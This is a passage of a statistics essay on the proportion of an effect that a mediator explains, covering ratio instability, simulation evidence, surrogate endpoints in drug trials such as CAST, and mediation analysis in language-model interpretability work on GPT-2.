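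The last row uses a common shortcut, which approximates the standard error of the ratio and then extends the interval 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. This works well in the large study, but in the small one it gives what looks like an ordinary imprecise result and leaves out all of the very large values.

Statisticians usually treat estimates as normally distributed, and the ratio of two normal variables has no finite mean. The ratio can exceed a large number t only when the denominator is within a distance of zero proportional to 1/t. The normal density is positive at zero, so the probability of this is also roughly proportional to 1/t. Ratios between 2t and 4t are therefore about half as probable as ratios between t and 2t, but they are twice as large, so both ranges add about the same amount to the mean. The same is true of each further doubling, so the sum grows without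 limit. If the two variables are independent and centred on zero, their ratio has a Cauchy distribution, for which the average of a thousand draws varies as much as a single draw.

The indirect effect ab is a product of two estimates, so it isn't exactly normally distributed. But the argument holds as long as the denominator can be near zero when the numerator is not. In the large study, the total effect is 10 standard errors from zero, so the samples that would ruin the average are so rare that they will never occur in practice, but they are common when the total effect is only one or two standard errors from zero.

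The statistician Edgar Fieller found a way to avoid the division. To test a candidate proportion ρ, one calculates the indirect effect minus ρ times the total effect, which should be zero if ρ is right. Ordinary methods for normal variables work for this difference, and the interval consists of every ρ for which the difference is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. If the small study estimates the total effect at exactly 2, Fieller's interval runs from 25 to 2,500 percent. If it estimates 1.5, the interval is everything above 29 percent and everything below −217 percent. This unbounded interval is accurate, because a total effect of 1.5 with a standard error of 1 could easily be zero. Fieller's interval is bounded only when the total effect differs significantly from zero.

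Psychologists more often use the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from their participants, with replacement, and calculate the proportion. They repeat this many times and take the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. This method doesn't require the ratio to have a normal or symmetric distribution. However, in practice the interval has two finite ends even when the data put no limit on the proportion.

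### Results from simulated samples

In a simulation, researchers choose the true effects, generate artificial samples from them and check how far the estimates are from the true values. *Statistical properties of four effect-size measures for mediation models* (Miočević, O’Rourke and colleagues, 2017) compared four ways of expressing an indirect effect (ab). The proportion mediated divides ab by the total effect, while the "ratio mediated" divides it by the direct effect. The partially standardised effect divides ab by the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of how much people differ on it. The fully standardised effect also multiplies by the standard deviation of the cause.

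They used the linear model without an interaction and set each of the paths a, b and c' to 0, 0.14, 0.39 or 0.59, for a zero, small, medium or large effect. With five sample sizes from 10 to 1,000, this made 320 combinations, and they generated 1,000 samples for each. They counted bias as excessive if the average error was more than 5 percent of the true value.

The standardised effects became steadily less biased and less variable as the samples grew, but the proportion and the ratio did not. The proportion and the ratio had excessive bias more often than the standardised effects with fewer than 500 participants, and also with 500 or 1,000 participants if the direct effect was zero or small. With at least 500 participants and a medium or large direct effect, none of the four measures had excessive bias.

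The simulation's settings suggest why the direct effect matters so much. If a and b are both 0.14 and there is no direct effect, the total effect is about 0.02. With 1,000 participants, its standard error is about 0.03, so roughly a quarter of samples will give a total effect below zero. If the direct effect is 0.39 instead, the total effect is 0.41, which is nine standard errors from zero even with only 500 participants. In seven of the 64 combinations of paths, the total effect is exactly zero, so the true proportion is undefined.

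The usual rule of thumb, that the proportion mediated needs at least 500 participants, comes from a 1995 simulation by MacKinnon, Warsi and Dwyer. Miočević and colleagues repeat the rule for continuous causes. For the ratio mediated, they cite the same simulation for minimums of 2,000 participants with a continuous cause and 5,000 with a binary cause. The distance of the total effect from zero, in standard errors, is a better guide than these minimums, because it can be larger in a study of 300 people than in a study of 3,000.

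Miočević and colleagues also checked bootstrap intervals, accepting a method if between 92.5 and 97.5 percent of its intervals contained the true value. Coverage for the ordinary bootstrap described above never fell below this range for the standardised effects, and did so for the proportion in only a few combinations with fewer than 1,000 participants. A "bias-corrected" version, which shifts the two ends of the interval to allow for skew, fell below the range more often. However, the ordinary intervals for the proportion were often too wide to be useful, and larger samples did not consistently make them narrower. In a model with two mediators, some intervals for the ratio mediated were more than 2,000 wide.

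Standardised effects avoid these problems because their denominator, the standard deviation of the outcome, is close to zero only if everyone has almost the same outcome. The standard deviation is also easy to estimate. With 100 participants, the estimate is typically off by about 7 percent.

Miočević and colleagues then applied the measures to a real trial, in which 1,315 high school football players received either a 14-session programme against steroid use or a pamphlet. The outcome was the players' confidence in their own training, and the mediator was how much they relied on the team for information. The proportion mediated was 29 percent, with a bootstrap interval from 10 to 79 percent. The interval was this wide even though the trial had well over 500 participants. Part of this uncertainty comes from the indirect effect. The partially standardised indirect effect was 0.078 standard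 deviations, with an interval from 0.028 to 0.135. The upper end of that interval was about five times the lower end, compared with nearly eight times for the proportion mediated.

When they added a second mediator, the perceived severity of steroid use, the tails of the distribution became visible. They ran a Bayesian version of the analysis, which produces a large set of values that are plausible given the data. For the ratio mediated, the median of these values was 0.598, and the middle 95 percent ran from 0.186 to 3.308. The mean was −0.526 (the minus sign is missing in the article's prose). A few values computed from a direct effect just below zero would be enough to pull the mean outside the interval and give it the wrong sign.

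The proportion mediated can be unstable even when causal effects are better identified. In *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis*, Carter, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) used simulations to test a method that mimics an experiment by using genetic variants, which people inherit more or less at random. With valid and strong genetic instruments, the method estimated mediated effects with little bias, even when unmeasured variables confounded the mediator and the outcome. But when the true total effect was zero, its estimates of the proportion mediated were implausible. They advise researchers who find no evidence of a total effect to consider whether to continue with a mediation analysis.

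### A liver enzyme with 38 percent mediated

In *Estimand Alignment and Implementation Sensitivity in Causal Mediation Analysis of Environmental Mixtures*, Odediran and Obeng-Gyasi (2026) used American survey data to ask whether pollutants affect the liver through diet. The cause was a mixture of lead, cadmium, mercury and two long-lasting industrial chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, and the mediator was an index of how strongly a person's diet promotes inflammation. Using data from 1,498 adults, they estimated how six liver measurements would change if all five pollutants rose together from the 25th to the 75th percentile. One of the proportions mediated in this analysis looks substantial only if the effects behind it are ignored.

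For GGT, a blood enzyme used to detect liver damage, the reported proportion mediated was 38.1 percent, with an interval from −65.6 to 77.1 percent. The total effect was −0.0019 on a logarithmic scale, a fall in GGT of about 0.2 percent, and the indirect effect was −0.0033. Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect gives 174 percent, which is outside the reported interval.

Both calculations are correct. In their Bayesian analysis, Odediran and Obeng-Gyasi calculated a separate ratio for every draw and then averaged the ratios. The average of many ratios generally differs from the ratio of two averages, and here the difference is very large because the total effect was so uncertain. Its interval ran from −0.2400 to 0.2210, so about half of the draws had a positive total effect and half a negative one, with many very close to zero.

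The standard deviation of the ratios for GGT was 22.1, or 2,210 percentage points. If the ratios were normally distributed, the middle 95 percent would span more than 8,000 points. They span only 143, so a few enormous ratios must produce almost all of the standard deviation. Those ratios can also move the mean. If we take the standard deviation at face value, the mean of even 10,000 independent draws would have a standard error of 22 points, so rerunning the analysis with different random numbers could easily change the mean from 38 percent to 10 or 60 percent.

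The other five outcomes show how this depends on the total effect. ALT, AST and alkaline phosphatase are also liver enzymes.

| Outcome | Total effect | Indirect effect | Indirect ÷ total | Reported proportion (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver fibrosis | −0.1986 | −0.0027 | 1.4% | 1.7% (−2.6 to 9.0) |
| Liver fat | −0.0447 | −0.0010 | 2.2% | 4.4% (−25.7 to 39.6) |
| ALT | −0.0572 | 0.0028 | −4.9% | 0.7% (−71.5 to 60.1) |
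| AST | −0.0139 | 0.0023 | −17% | −3.7% (−81.7 to 87.1) |
| Alkaline phosphatase | −0.0442 | −0.0014 | 3.2% | −0.1% (−46.2 to 46.7) |
| GGT | −0.0019 | −0.0033 | 174% | 38.1% (−65.6 to 77.1) |

Liver fibrosis (scarring) is the only outcome whose total effect had an interval excluding zero. It is also the only one for which the two calculations roughly agree and the interval is reasonably narrow.

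In a second analysis, Odediran and Obeng-Gyasi adjusted for more health measurements, such as cholesterol and blood pressure. The proportion mediated fell from 38.1 to −4.4 percent for GGT. For ALT it rose from 0.7 to 43.2 percent, although the indirect effect was 0.0028 in both analyses. The 43.2 percent also has the opposite sign from the ratio of the two point estimates, which is about −7 percent.

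Odediran and Obeng-Gyasi attribute the discrepancies to heavy tails and warn readers not to take the percentages as literal fractions of the effect. They conclude that there is little evidence that diet mediated the mixture's effect on any of the six outcomes. A literature review that quoted only the "38.1 percent" would give the opposite impression.

They also tested whether their methods would have detected a real indirect effect. They kept the pollutant levels and background characteristics of people in the survey, simulated diets and liver outcomes with a known indirect effect of −0.0394, and repeated this 100 times with 1,000 people each. The method they used for the liver analysis, which adds up the predictions of many decision trees, produced an interval that excluded zero in only one of the 100 repetitions. Its intervals were on average 22 times as wide as the size of the true effect.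 Another method, which bases its predictions on similar cases, never excluded zero, and its average estimate had the wrong sign. So the survey analysis could have missed an effect of this size, even with three times the recommended 500 participants.

The proportion mediated can also be wrong when the total effect is large and well estimated. In simulations where the mediator's effect depended on pollutant levels, the tree method underestimated the indirect effect by 36 percent with 300 people and by 26 percent with 1,000. In the worst case, with ten interacting pollutants, it wrongly assigned 51 percent of the indirect effect to the direct effect, while its estimate of the total effect stayed about right. The rival method's estimates were close to the true values in these simulations.

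Software can cause similar mistakes. Odediran and Obeng-Gyasi found that the released version of a package for the rival method used the wrong pollutant level in one step. This made every estimated indirect effect approximately zero, so the proportion mediated would be close to zero too. Because an absence of mediation is a believable result, the output did not look wrong, and they discovered the error only by reimplementing the method independently and comparing the two versions.

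### How researchers report it

*Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* (Rijnhart, Lamp and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 174 epidemiological studies from 2015 to 2019. Of these, 65 (37 percent) reported the proportion mediated, six reported a standardised effect, and the other 103 reported no effect size for mediation. Twenty-one of the 65 studies that reported the proportion had fewer than 500 participants. Studies that used the newer causal definitions of direct and indirect effects reported the proportion more often (19 of 23) than studies that used the traditional product of coefficients or a similar method (43 of 123).

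The proportion has no single value when the cause and the mediator interact, as they did in the tutoring example, but only 17 of the 174 studies tested for an interaction. Eight of the 17 found a significant interaction, and two of those eight accounted for it when calculating the effects.

Rijnhart and colleagues advise against using the proportion mediated in small samples and in models with inconsistent mediation. They add that it can mislead when the effects are too small to matter. Suppose a tutoring scheme raises the average exam mark from 60.0 to 60.1, and 0.09 of the increase comes from extra study at home. A study with enough pupils could precisely estimate the proportion mediated at 90 percent. But a headteacher who read only the percentage might start a homework club for a gain of less than a tenth of a mark. Reporting the total effect next to the percentage would prevent this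 misreading, whereas collecting more data would not.

### Full and partial mediation

Many researchers classify mediation as "partial" or "full" (or "complete") instead of reporting a percentage. They add the mediator to a regression and call the mediation partial if the direct effect is still statistically significant, and full if it is not. This practice goes back to a procedure that the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny popularised in 1986, which infers mediation from a series of significance tests. Rijnhart and colleagues found that fourteen of the studies in their review still used that procedure, and note that it does not necessarily produce an estimate of the indirect effect.

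"Full mediation" implies that the direct effect is zero, but a non-significant estimate only means that zero could not be ruled out. Suppose a treatment has a true direct effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and half of the participants receive it. A study of 100 people will fail to detect this effect about 83 percent of the time, and a study of 1,000 will fail about 12 percent of the time. If both studies detect the indirect effect, researchers are much more likely to claim full mediation from the smaller one, even though its evidence is weaker.

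In the steroid trial, the proportion mediated was 41 percent with both mediators in the model, and its ordinary bootstrap interval ran from 19 to 106 percent. When the indirect effect is positive, the proportion can exceed 100 percent only if the direct effect is negative, so at least 2.5 percent of the bootstrap samples must have had a negative direct effect. A bootstrap interval for the direct effect would therefore include zero, and a researcher following the convention would report full mediation even though the estimated proportion was 41 percent.

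To support a claim of full mediation, a study would need an interval for the direct effect that excludes any effect large enough to matter. Even then, the direct effect could be near zero because two unmeasured routes cancel each other out.

"Partial mediation" has the opposite weakness, because it conveys very little. The label applies whether a mediator carries 5 percent or 95 percent of the effect, and in a large enough study it will apply to almost any mediator. The estimated direct and indirect effects, each with an interval, give all the information in the labels and also show how large the effects are.

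### Other effect sizes, and when the proportion is usable

The psychologists Kristopher Preacher and Ken Kelley argued in 2011 that an effect size should have an interpretable scale, come with a confidence interval and not depend on the sample size. The proportion mediated has an interpretable scale when the direct and indirect effects have the same sign. Researchers can calculate a confidence interval for it, but the interval may be useless. The true proportion doesn't depend on the sample size, but its estimate can be badly biased in small samples.

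Preacher and Kelley proposed an alternative that expresses the indirect effect as a fraction of the largest indirect effect the data would have allowed. Wen and Fan later criticised it because a larger indirect effect can get a lower score. Another alternative, the part of the outcome's variance that the indirect effect explains, can be negative.

Miočević and colleagues recommend the standardised effects. If the cause is membership of a treatment group, they prefer the partially standardised version, since "one standard deviation of treatment" means little. But a standardised effect depends on how much the people in the study differ. The same improvement in marks is a larger fraction of a standard deviation in a selective school, where marks are similar, than in a mixed one. Researchers also have no agreed standards for what counts as a small or large standardised indirect effect. When the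 outcome has familiar units, such as exam marks or kilograms, it is simplest to report the indirect effect in those units.

None of these measures gives the share of the effect that the mediator carries, which readers sometimes want to know. Asking for that share is reasonable when the total effect is well established and large enough to matter, and the direct and indirect effects have the same sign. The fibrosis result comes close to meeting these conditions. Its total effect was a fall of about 18 percent, nearly three standard errors from zero, and the upper end of the interval for the proportion was 9 percent. Odediran and Obeng-Gyasi themselves doubt that the mixture protects the liver, but if the causal assumptions hold, diet probably carried no more than about a tenth of the effect. Most readers would not have inferred this from the indirect effect of −0.0027.

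## Surrogate endpoints in drug trials: when a share of the effect was meant to justify a substitution

Psychologists and epidemiologists mostly use the proportion mediated to describe an effect. In medicine, statisticians proposed using the same ratio to decide whether later trials could stop measuring the outcome. Doctors may have to follow patients for years before enough have died or had heart attacks to show whether a drug works. A surrogate endpoint is an earlier or easier measurement, such as cholesterol level or tumour size, that stands in for the outcome patients care about. If a drug's whole effect on survival ran through tumour size, it would seem reasonable to measure only tumour size.

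### Prentice's criterion

Under the strict definition that the statistician Ross Prentice (1989) proposed in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, a variable is a surrogate only if testing whether treatments affect it differently is also a valid test of whether they affect the true outcome differently. To make this checkable, he required that the surrogate predict the outcome. He also required that patients with the same surrogate history have the same rate of the outcome whichever treatment they received, so the treatment should have no effect left once researchers adjust for the surrogate.

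His example of breast cancer screening shows how demanding this is. If researchers want to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths, they have to define "advanced" broadly enough that the cancers left out carry almost no risk of death. They also have to define it narrowly enough that screened and unscreened women with advanced cancer die at the same rate. Widening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

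A surrogate that meets the requirement can still mislead if its effects cancel. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) gives a constructed example with 500 patients in each group.

| Surrogate level | Risk of the outcome | Untreated patients | Treated patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 50 | 150 |
| Middle | 50% | 300 | 100 |
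| High | 80% | 150 | 250 |

The risk at each level of the surrogate is the same with or without treatment, as Prentice required. The treatment changes the surrogate by moving patients from the middle to both extremes. But 280 patients in each group have the outcome, so the treatment has no overall effect on it. Prentice assumed that such exact cancellation does not occur, and noted that researchers would need to justify the assumption.

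Prentice's definition also ties a surrogate to particular treatments. Blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when comparing two blood pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing two cholesterol drugs. He was "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea of surrogate endpoints. He pointed to a large prevention trial in which the intervention improved blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected difference in deaths from heart disease.

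### The proportion of treatment effect explained

Prentice's criterion requires researchers to show that an effect is zero, and a non-significant result cannot show that, for the same reason that it cannot establish full mediation. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, therefore suggested estimating how much of the effect the surrogate accounts for:

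proportion explained = 1 − (treatment effect adjusted for the surrogate / unadjusted treatment effect)

This is Alwin and Hauser's calculation, now used to judge a surrogate endpoint. Freedman and colleagues wanted the lower end of the estimate's 95 percent confidence interval, not just the estimate itself, to exceed a chosen value such as 0.5 or 0.75. The data would then give convincing evidence that the surrogate explained at least half or three quarters of the effect.

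They tried this on a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol. After the first year, 168 of 1,918 men on placebo and 130 of 1,888 on the drug had a heart attack or died of heart disease. They used logistic regression, which measures effects as changes in the logarithm of the odds (the number of people with the event divided by the number without it). The drug's effect was −0.261, or 23 percent lower odds. Adjusting for each man's cholesterol after one year shrank the effect to −0.131. The proportion explained was therefore 1 − 0.131/0.261, or 49.8 percent.

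They used Fieller's method to calculate a 95 percent interval of 7 to 591 percent, which they called too wide to convey useful information. The unadjusted effect was only 2.1 standard errors from zero, and dividing by such an uncertain number makes the proportion unstable, as simulations in psychology have also found. A separate test showed that adjusting for cholesterol reduced the effect by more than chance would explain, so cholesterol seemed to account for some of the benefit.

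Freedman and colleagues also calculated how often a perfect surrogate, one that explains the whole treatment effect, would pass their test. The results below assume a correlation of 0.9 between the adjusted and unadjusted estimates, about what they found in the cholesterol trial.

| Unadjusted effect, in standard errors | Chance of showing at least 50% explained | Chance of showing at least 75% explained |
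|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 9% |
| 4 | 92% | 25% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 48% |
| 8 | almost 100% | 73% |

They concluded that the ratio requires an effect at least four standard errors from zero. Researchers usually plan a trial to have an 80 or 90 percent chance of detecting the effect they expect, which places that effect about 2.8 or 3.2 standard errors from zero. Reaching four would take between one and a half and two times as many patients, and reaching eight would take at least six times as many. Even at eight, a perfect surrogate would fail the 75 percent test about a quarter of the time.

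### Problems with the ratio

Buyse and Molenberghs noticed that, under the four-standard-error rule, researchers can estimate the proportion well only when they have already established the treatment's effect on the true outcome beyond doubt. Yet researchers want a surrogate because that effect is hard to establish. They can't avoid the problem by validating a surrogate once, on an old drug, and using it for new ones, because the proportion is specific to the treatment in the trial. Buyse and Molenberghs warned that even a formally validated surrogate is open to question for a new treatment, especially one that works by a different biological route.

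Their example was a trial of interferon-alpha in 190 patients with macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys sight. The outcome was losing at least three lines on a reading chart after a year, and the surrogate was losing at least two lines after six months. The surrogate predicted the outcome very well, since patients with the earlier loss had 19 times the odds of the later one. The drug turned out to be harmful and roughly doubled the odds of both losses. Yet the proportion explained was only 45 percent, with an interval from −30 to 435 percent. With ten times as many patients and the same results, the interval would have run from 22 to 75 percent.

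A low proportion for such a good predictor is less surprising once we separate what goes into it. For normally distributed measurements, let α be the treatment's effect on the surrogate and β its effect on the outcome, both in standard deviations, and let ρ be the correlation between surrogate and outcome among patients on the same treatment. A patient whose surrogate is one standard deviation higher is then expected to have an outcome ρ standard deviations higher. Adjusting for the surrogate therefore subtracts ρα from the treatment effect, leaving β − ρα, and

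proportion explained = ρα / β

A drug with α = 1 and β = 0.5 gets 160 percent if the correlation is 0.8, and 200 percent if the surrogate predicts outcomes perfectly within each group. Drugs can easily affect an early marker more strongly than a distant outcome, so values above 100 percent need not come from sampling error. The formula also gives 50 percent when the correlation is perfect and α is half of β, and again when the correlation is 0.25 and α is twice β. Buyse and Molenberghs argued for reporting the adjusted association (here ρ) and the relative effect (β/α) separately.

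The result also depends on the statistical model. Freedman and colleagues described a surrogate that explains 50 percent of an effect on the log-odds scale and 73 percent on the scale of excess odds, and conceded that the choice between scales is often somewhat arbitrary. Logistic regression can also give a nonzero proportion when the drug does not affect the marker. Suppose half the patients in each group have a low marker and half have a high one. Without the drug, their risks are 20 and 80 percent. The drug divides the odds by four at both levels, which lowers the risks to 5.9 and 50 percent. The average risk falls from 50 to 27.9 percent, but this divides the overall odds by only 2.6. The adjusted effect is therefore larger than the unadjusted one, and the formula gives −46 percent instead of zero.

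Lin, Fleming and De Gruttola (1997), in *Estimating the Proportion of Treatment Effect Explained by a Surrogate Marker*, extended the ratio to trials that measure the time until an event and found a related difficulty. The usual model for these trials assumes that a treatment multiplies the event rate by the same factor throughout. If this is true among patients with the same marker level, it is generally false for all patients together, because high-risk patients have their events first, and at different speeds in the two groups. The ratio is calculated from a regression with the surrogate and a regression without it, so it often relies on two models that cannot both be right.

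### CAST and the surrogate paradox

After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress these extra beats prevent deaths. Its investigators first gave every patient one of three drugs, then randomised only those whose extra beats the drug suppressed to receive either that drug or a placebo. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 1,727 of the 2,309 patients recruited by March 1989 were randomised. The surrogate, the frequency of extra beats, had therefore already improved on the drug in every patient in both groups.

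The investigators stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. The later report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), gives the deaths over an average of ten months of follow-up.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart-related causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
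| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Most of the excess deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The investigators did not know how the drugs had caused these deaths.

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a marker and a better marker predicts a better outcome, but the treatment still makes the outcome worse. The drug may do harm in some other way, or the marker may be only a sign of danger. If damaged heart muscle causes both extra beats and sudden death, suppressing the beats leaves the damage in place. The paradox can arise even when a drug acts only through the marker. For example, a drug might improve the marker in 90 patients out of 100, for whom this makes no difference to the outcome, and worsen it in the other ten, who die as a result. The average marker would improve and deaths would rise, although the true proportion mediated is 100 percent.

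Freedman and colleagues proposed the proportion explained three years after the CAST investigators had stopped the two drugs, so the trial was not a test of that measure, though it is sometimes treated as evidence against it. The trial refuted the simpler inference that because extra beats predict death, a drug that suppresses them must save lives. A computed proportion might have revealed the problem. Suppose suppression by itself had lowered the risk of death by half a percentage point (an invented figure). The drugs raised the risk by 4.8 points in total, so the proportion would have been −0.5/4.8, or about −10 percent. The negative sign would have shown that the drugs' benefit through the surrogate was opposite in direction to their overall effect. But nobody could have calculated the proportion without first counting the deaths, which a surrogate is meant to make unnecessary. A high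 proportion from some earlier, safer drug would not have shown that encainide was dangerous.

### Validation across trials

Fleming and DeMets write in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that a surrogate can replace the outcome only if a treatment's effect on the surrogate reliably predicts its effect on the outcome. Researchers can test this directly if they have enough trials that measured both. They plot each trial as a point on a graph, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on the outcome on the other. If the points lie close to a line, researchers can use the line to predict a new drug's effect on the outcome from its effect on the surrogate.

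Buyse and Molenberghs's relative effect is the slope of a line drawn from the origin through a single trial's one point. In the eye trial it was 0.94, with an interval from 0.20 to 3.15, so it was not precise either. A single trial also cannot show whether the relationship is linear or passes through the origin. Buyse and Molenberghs recommended pooling patient data from several trials. *Surrogate markers and survival in women receiving first-line combination anthracycline chemotherapy*, an analysis of breast cancer trials, did not force its line through the origin, because doing so can create a spurious association. If the line misses the origin, a drug that leaves the surrogate unchanged would still be expected to change survival.

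*Combining Correlated Outcomes and Surrogate Endpoints in a Network Meta-Analysis* applied the method to 49 studies of colorectal cancer. The two surrogates were the response rate, which is the share of patients whose tumours respond to treatment, and progression-free survival, which is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. The slope relating effects on progression-free survival to those on overall survival was 0.79 (interval 0.49 to 1.09). If we apply this slope to the logarithms of the rates, the usual scale, a drug that cuts the rate of progression or death by 30 percent should cut the death rate by about 25 percent. The analysis also predicted effects on overall survival for 22 comparisons, of which 17 had reported only response rates and five had reported both surrogates. None of the predicted effects differed significantly from zero. So even with 49 studies and a clear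 relationship for one of the surrogates, predictions for individual treatments may not show whether a drug extends life.

The main advantage of this method is that it estimates both effects in each trial by comparing randomised groups. The proportion explained instead depends on comparing treated and untreated patients who have the same surrogate level after treatment, and randomisation does not make those patients alike. A man whose cholesterol is 230 on a drug might have had 280 without it, whereas an untreated man at 230 has that level without a drug.

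Comparing trials shows how well a surrogate predicts a drug's benefit, whereas the proportion estimates how much of the benefit passes through the surrogate. Suppose three doses of a drug lower cholesterol by 10, 20 and 30 units and prevent 5, 10 and 15 heart attacks per thousand people, but half of the benefit comes from a separate effect on blood clotting that also grows with the dose. The fall in cholesterol then exactly predicts the number of heart attacks prevented, though it mediates only 50 percent of the effect. A new drug that lowered cholesterol without affecting clotting would prevent fewer heart attacks than predicted. The prediction is therefore safest for drugs that work in the same way as those already tested, and its accuracy does not show how they work.

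### The return of the measure

Wang and Taylor redefined the proportion in 2002, in *A measure of the proportion of treatment effect explained*, and most of the recent work builds on their version. It is (Δ − Δ_S)/Δ, where Δ is the difference in average outcomes between treated and untreated patients and Δ_S is a residual effect. *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners*, from 2025, defines Δ_S using patients whose surrogate would be the same with or without treatment. It is the treatment's effect on these patients at each surrogate level, averaged over the levels found in the untreated group.

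*Correcting for Missing Data When Evaluating Surrogate Markers in a Clinical Trial* (2026) gives the formula for a linear model in which treatment and surrogate interact:

proportion explained = (β₂ + β₃)(α₁ − α₀) / [β₁ + (β₂ + β₃)α₁ − β₂α₀]

Here β₁, β₂ and β₃ are the coefficients for the treatment, the surrogate and their interaction, and α₀ and α₁ are the average surrogate levels without and with treatment. In the tutoring example, the coefficients are 4, 3 and 1 and the hours of study are two and six, so the formula gives 16/22, or 73 percent. The numerator is the total indirect effect, so the modern measure is the proportion mediated with the whole mediated interaction assigned to the surrogate. It avoids the artefact of logistic regression because it uses differences in averages. For the marker that the drug did not affect, the total and residual effects are both 22.1 percentage points,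 so the proportion is zero.

Other recent methods also drop the linear model. *A Surrogate Measure for Time-Varying Biomarkers in Randomized Clinical Trials* estimated how much of the benefit of HIV treatment was explained by its effect on the amount of virus in the blood. The proportion rose from 0.18 in the second quarter after randomisation to 1.12 in the sixth. A rise makes biological sense because the drugs work by suppressing the virus, but the last value shows that an estimate can exceed 100 percent even without model assumptions. In simulations with 20,000 people, the true proportion for a perfect surrogate was 0.75 when it was measured early and 1.00 when it was measured later. A low proportion may therefore mean only that researchers measured the right marker too soon.

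The old thresholds are also still used, in a looser form. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Jointly Longitudinal Outcomes and Surrogate Markers* (2026), which extends the proportion to repeated measurements, notes that researchers often call a surrogate strong if either the estimate or its lower limit exceeds 0.5 or 0.75. Whether they use the estimate or the lower limit can make a large difference. In the cholesterol trial, the estimate was 0.498, just below the 0.5 threshold, but the lower limit was 0.07.

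Some newer work relies less on the surrogate. In *Efficient Testing Using Surrogate Information*, Knowlton and Parast (2025) allow for a surrogate that is valid for some kinds of patient but not others. Their method uses the surrogate for the first group and measures the true outcome in the second, so a trial still saves some of the cost.

Another line of work avoids division. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) builds on a rank-based method that Parast, Cai and Tian published in 2024. The method measures the treatment's effect on the outcome by how often a treated patient does better than an untreated one, measures its effect on the surrogate the same way, and takes the difference. If the treated patient does better in 70 percent of pairs on the outcome and 68 percent on the surrogate, the difference is two percentage points. This difference remains well defined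 when the treatment has no effect. But it could also be zero because the treatment affects the marker and the outcome equally through unrelated routes. The 2026 paper extends the method to many candidate markers and several trials, which can show whether the two effects keep matching when the treatment or the patients change.

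## Tracing where facts are stored, and whether the score predicts where editing works

Interpretability researchers have used a share of an effect to predict the result of a different intervention, much as statisticians hoped to replace an outcome with a surrogate. If restoring a component brings back much of a model's knowledge of a fact, that component seems a good place to change the fact. Researchers could test this prediction more directly than a medical one, because they could edit copies of the same model in many places and compare the results.

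### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) described their paper, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, as a first attempt to interpret language models with mediation analysis. They studied gender bias in several sizes of GPT-2. In their example, after "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent. They measured bias as the probability of the word that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the word that fits it, which is 0.14 here. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probability of "he" rose to 31.5 percent and that of "she" fell to 2.4 percent, which raised the ratio to 13.1.

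They expressed every effect as a proportional change in this ratio, so the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure the natural direct effect, they gave the model "man" but held a mediator, such as a single neuron, at its value for "nurse". To measure the pure indirect effect, they gave the model "nurse" but set the mediator to its value for "man". They averaged the results over 2,873 prompts, which they built from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions.

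For attention heads, they used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits the stereotype because it makes "she" the nurse, while "was screaming" goes against it because it makes "she" the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and used each head's attention weights as the mediator. These weights determine how much the head draws on each earlier word. In GPT-2 small, changing ten heads had as much effect as changing all 144.

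The sum of the heads' separate effects differed from the effect of changing all the heads together by 0.7 to 11.3 percent, depending on the model and dataset. The direct and indirect effects also roughly summed to the total effect, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the model is far from linear. Because they measured the pure indirect effect, the two add up to the total only if there is little interaction, unlike in the names task.

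In GPT-2 small, the neurons' separate effects summed to 4.0, but changing all of them together had an effect of 112.3. In the largest model, the figures were 2.9 and 225.2. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons act in synergy.

Much of this gap could come from the scale. The logarithm of the ratio is the logit difference between "he" and "she", so effects that add in the logit difference multiply in the ratio. Suppose 100 neurons each raise the ratio by 4.84 percent and don't interact in the logits. Their separate effects sum to 4.84, but together they multiply the ratio by about 113, an effect of 112. The heads' effects were much smaller (the total effect in GPT-2 small was 0.25), and multiplying and adding give similar results for small effects. However, Vig and colleagues report that their results were robust to other measures of bias, so the scale may not explain the whole gap.

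### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used mediation analysis to look for where a model stores facts. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of restoring that leaves the prompt's wording unchanged. For example, GPT-2 XL should complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), so the model would probably give a wrong answer. They then restored the activation at one token and one layer and recomputed everything after it. They measured the total effect and the pure indirect effect as changes in the probability of "Seattle".

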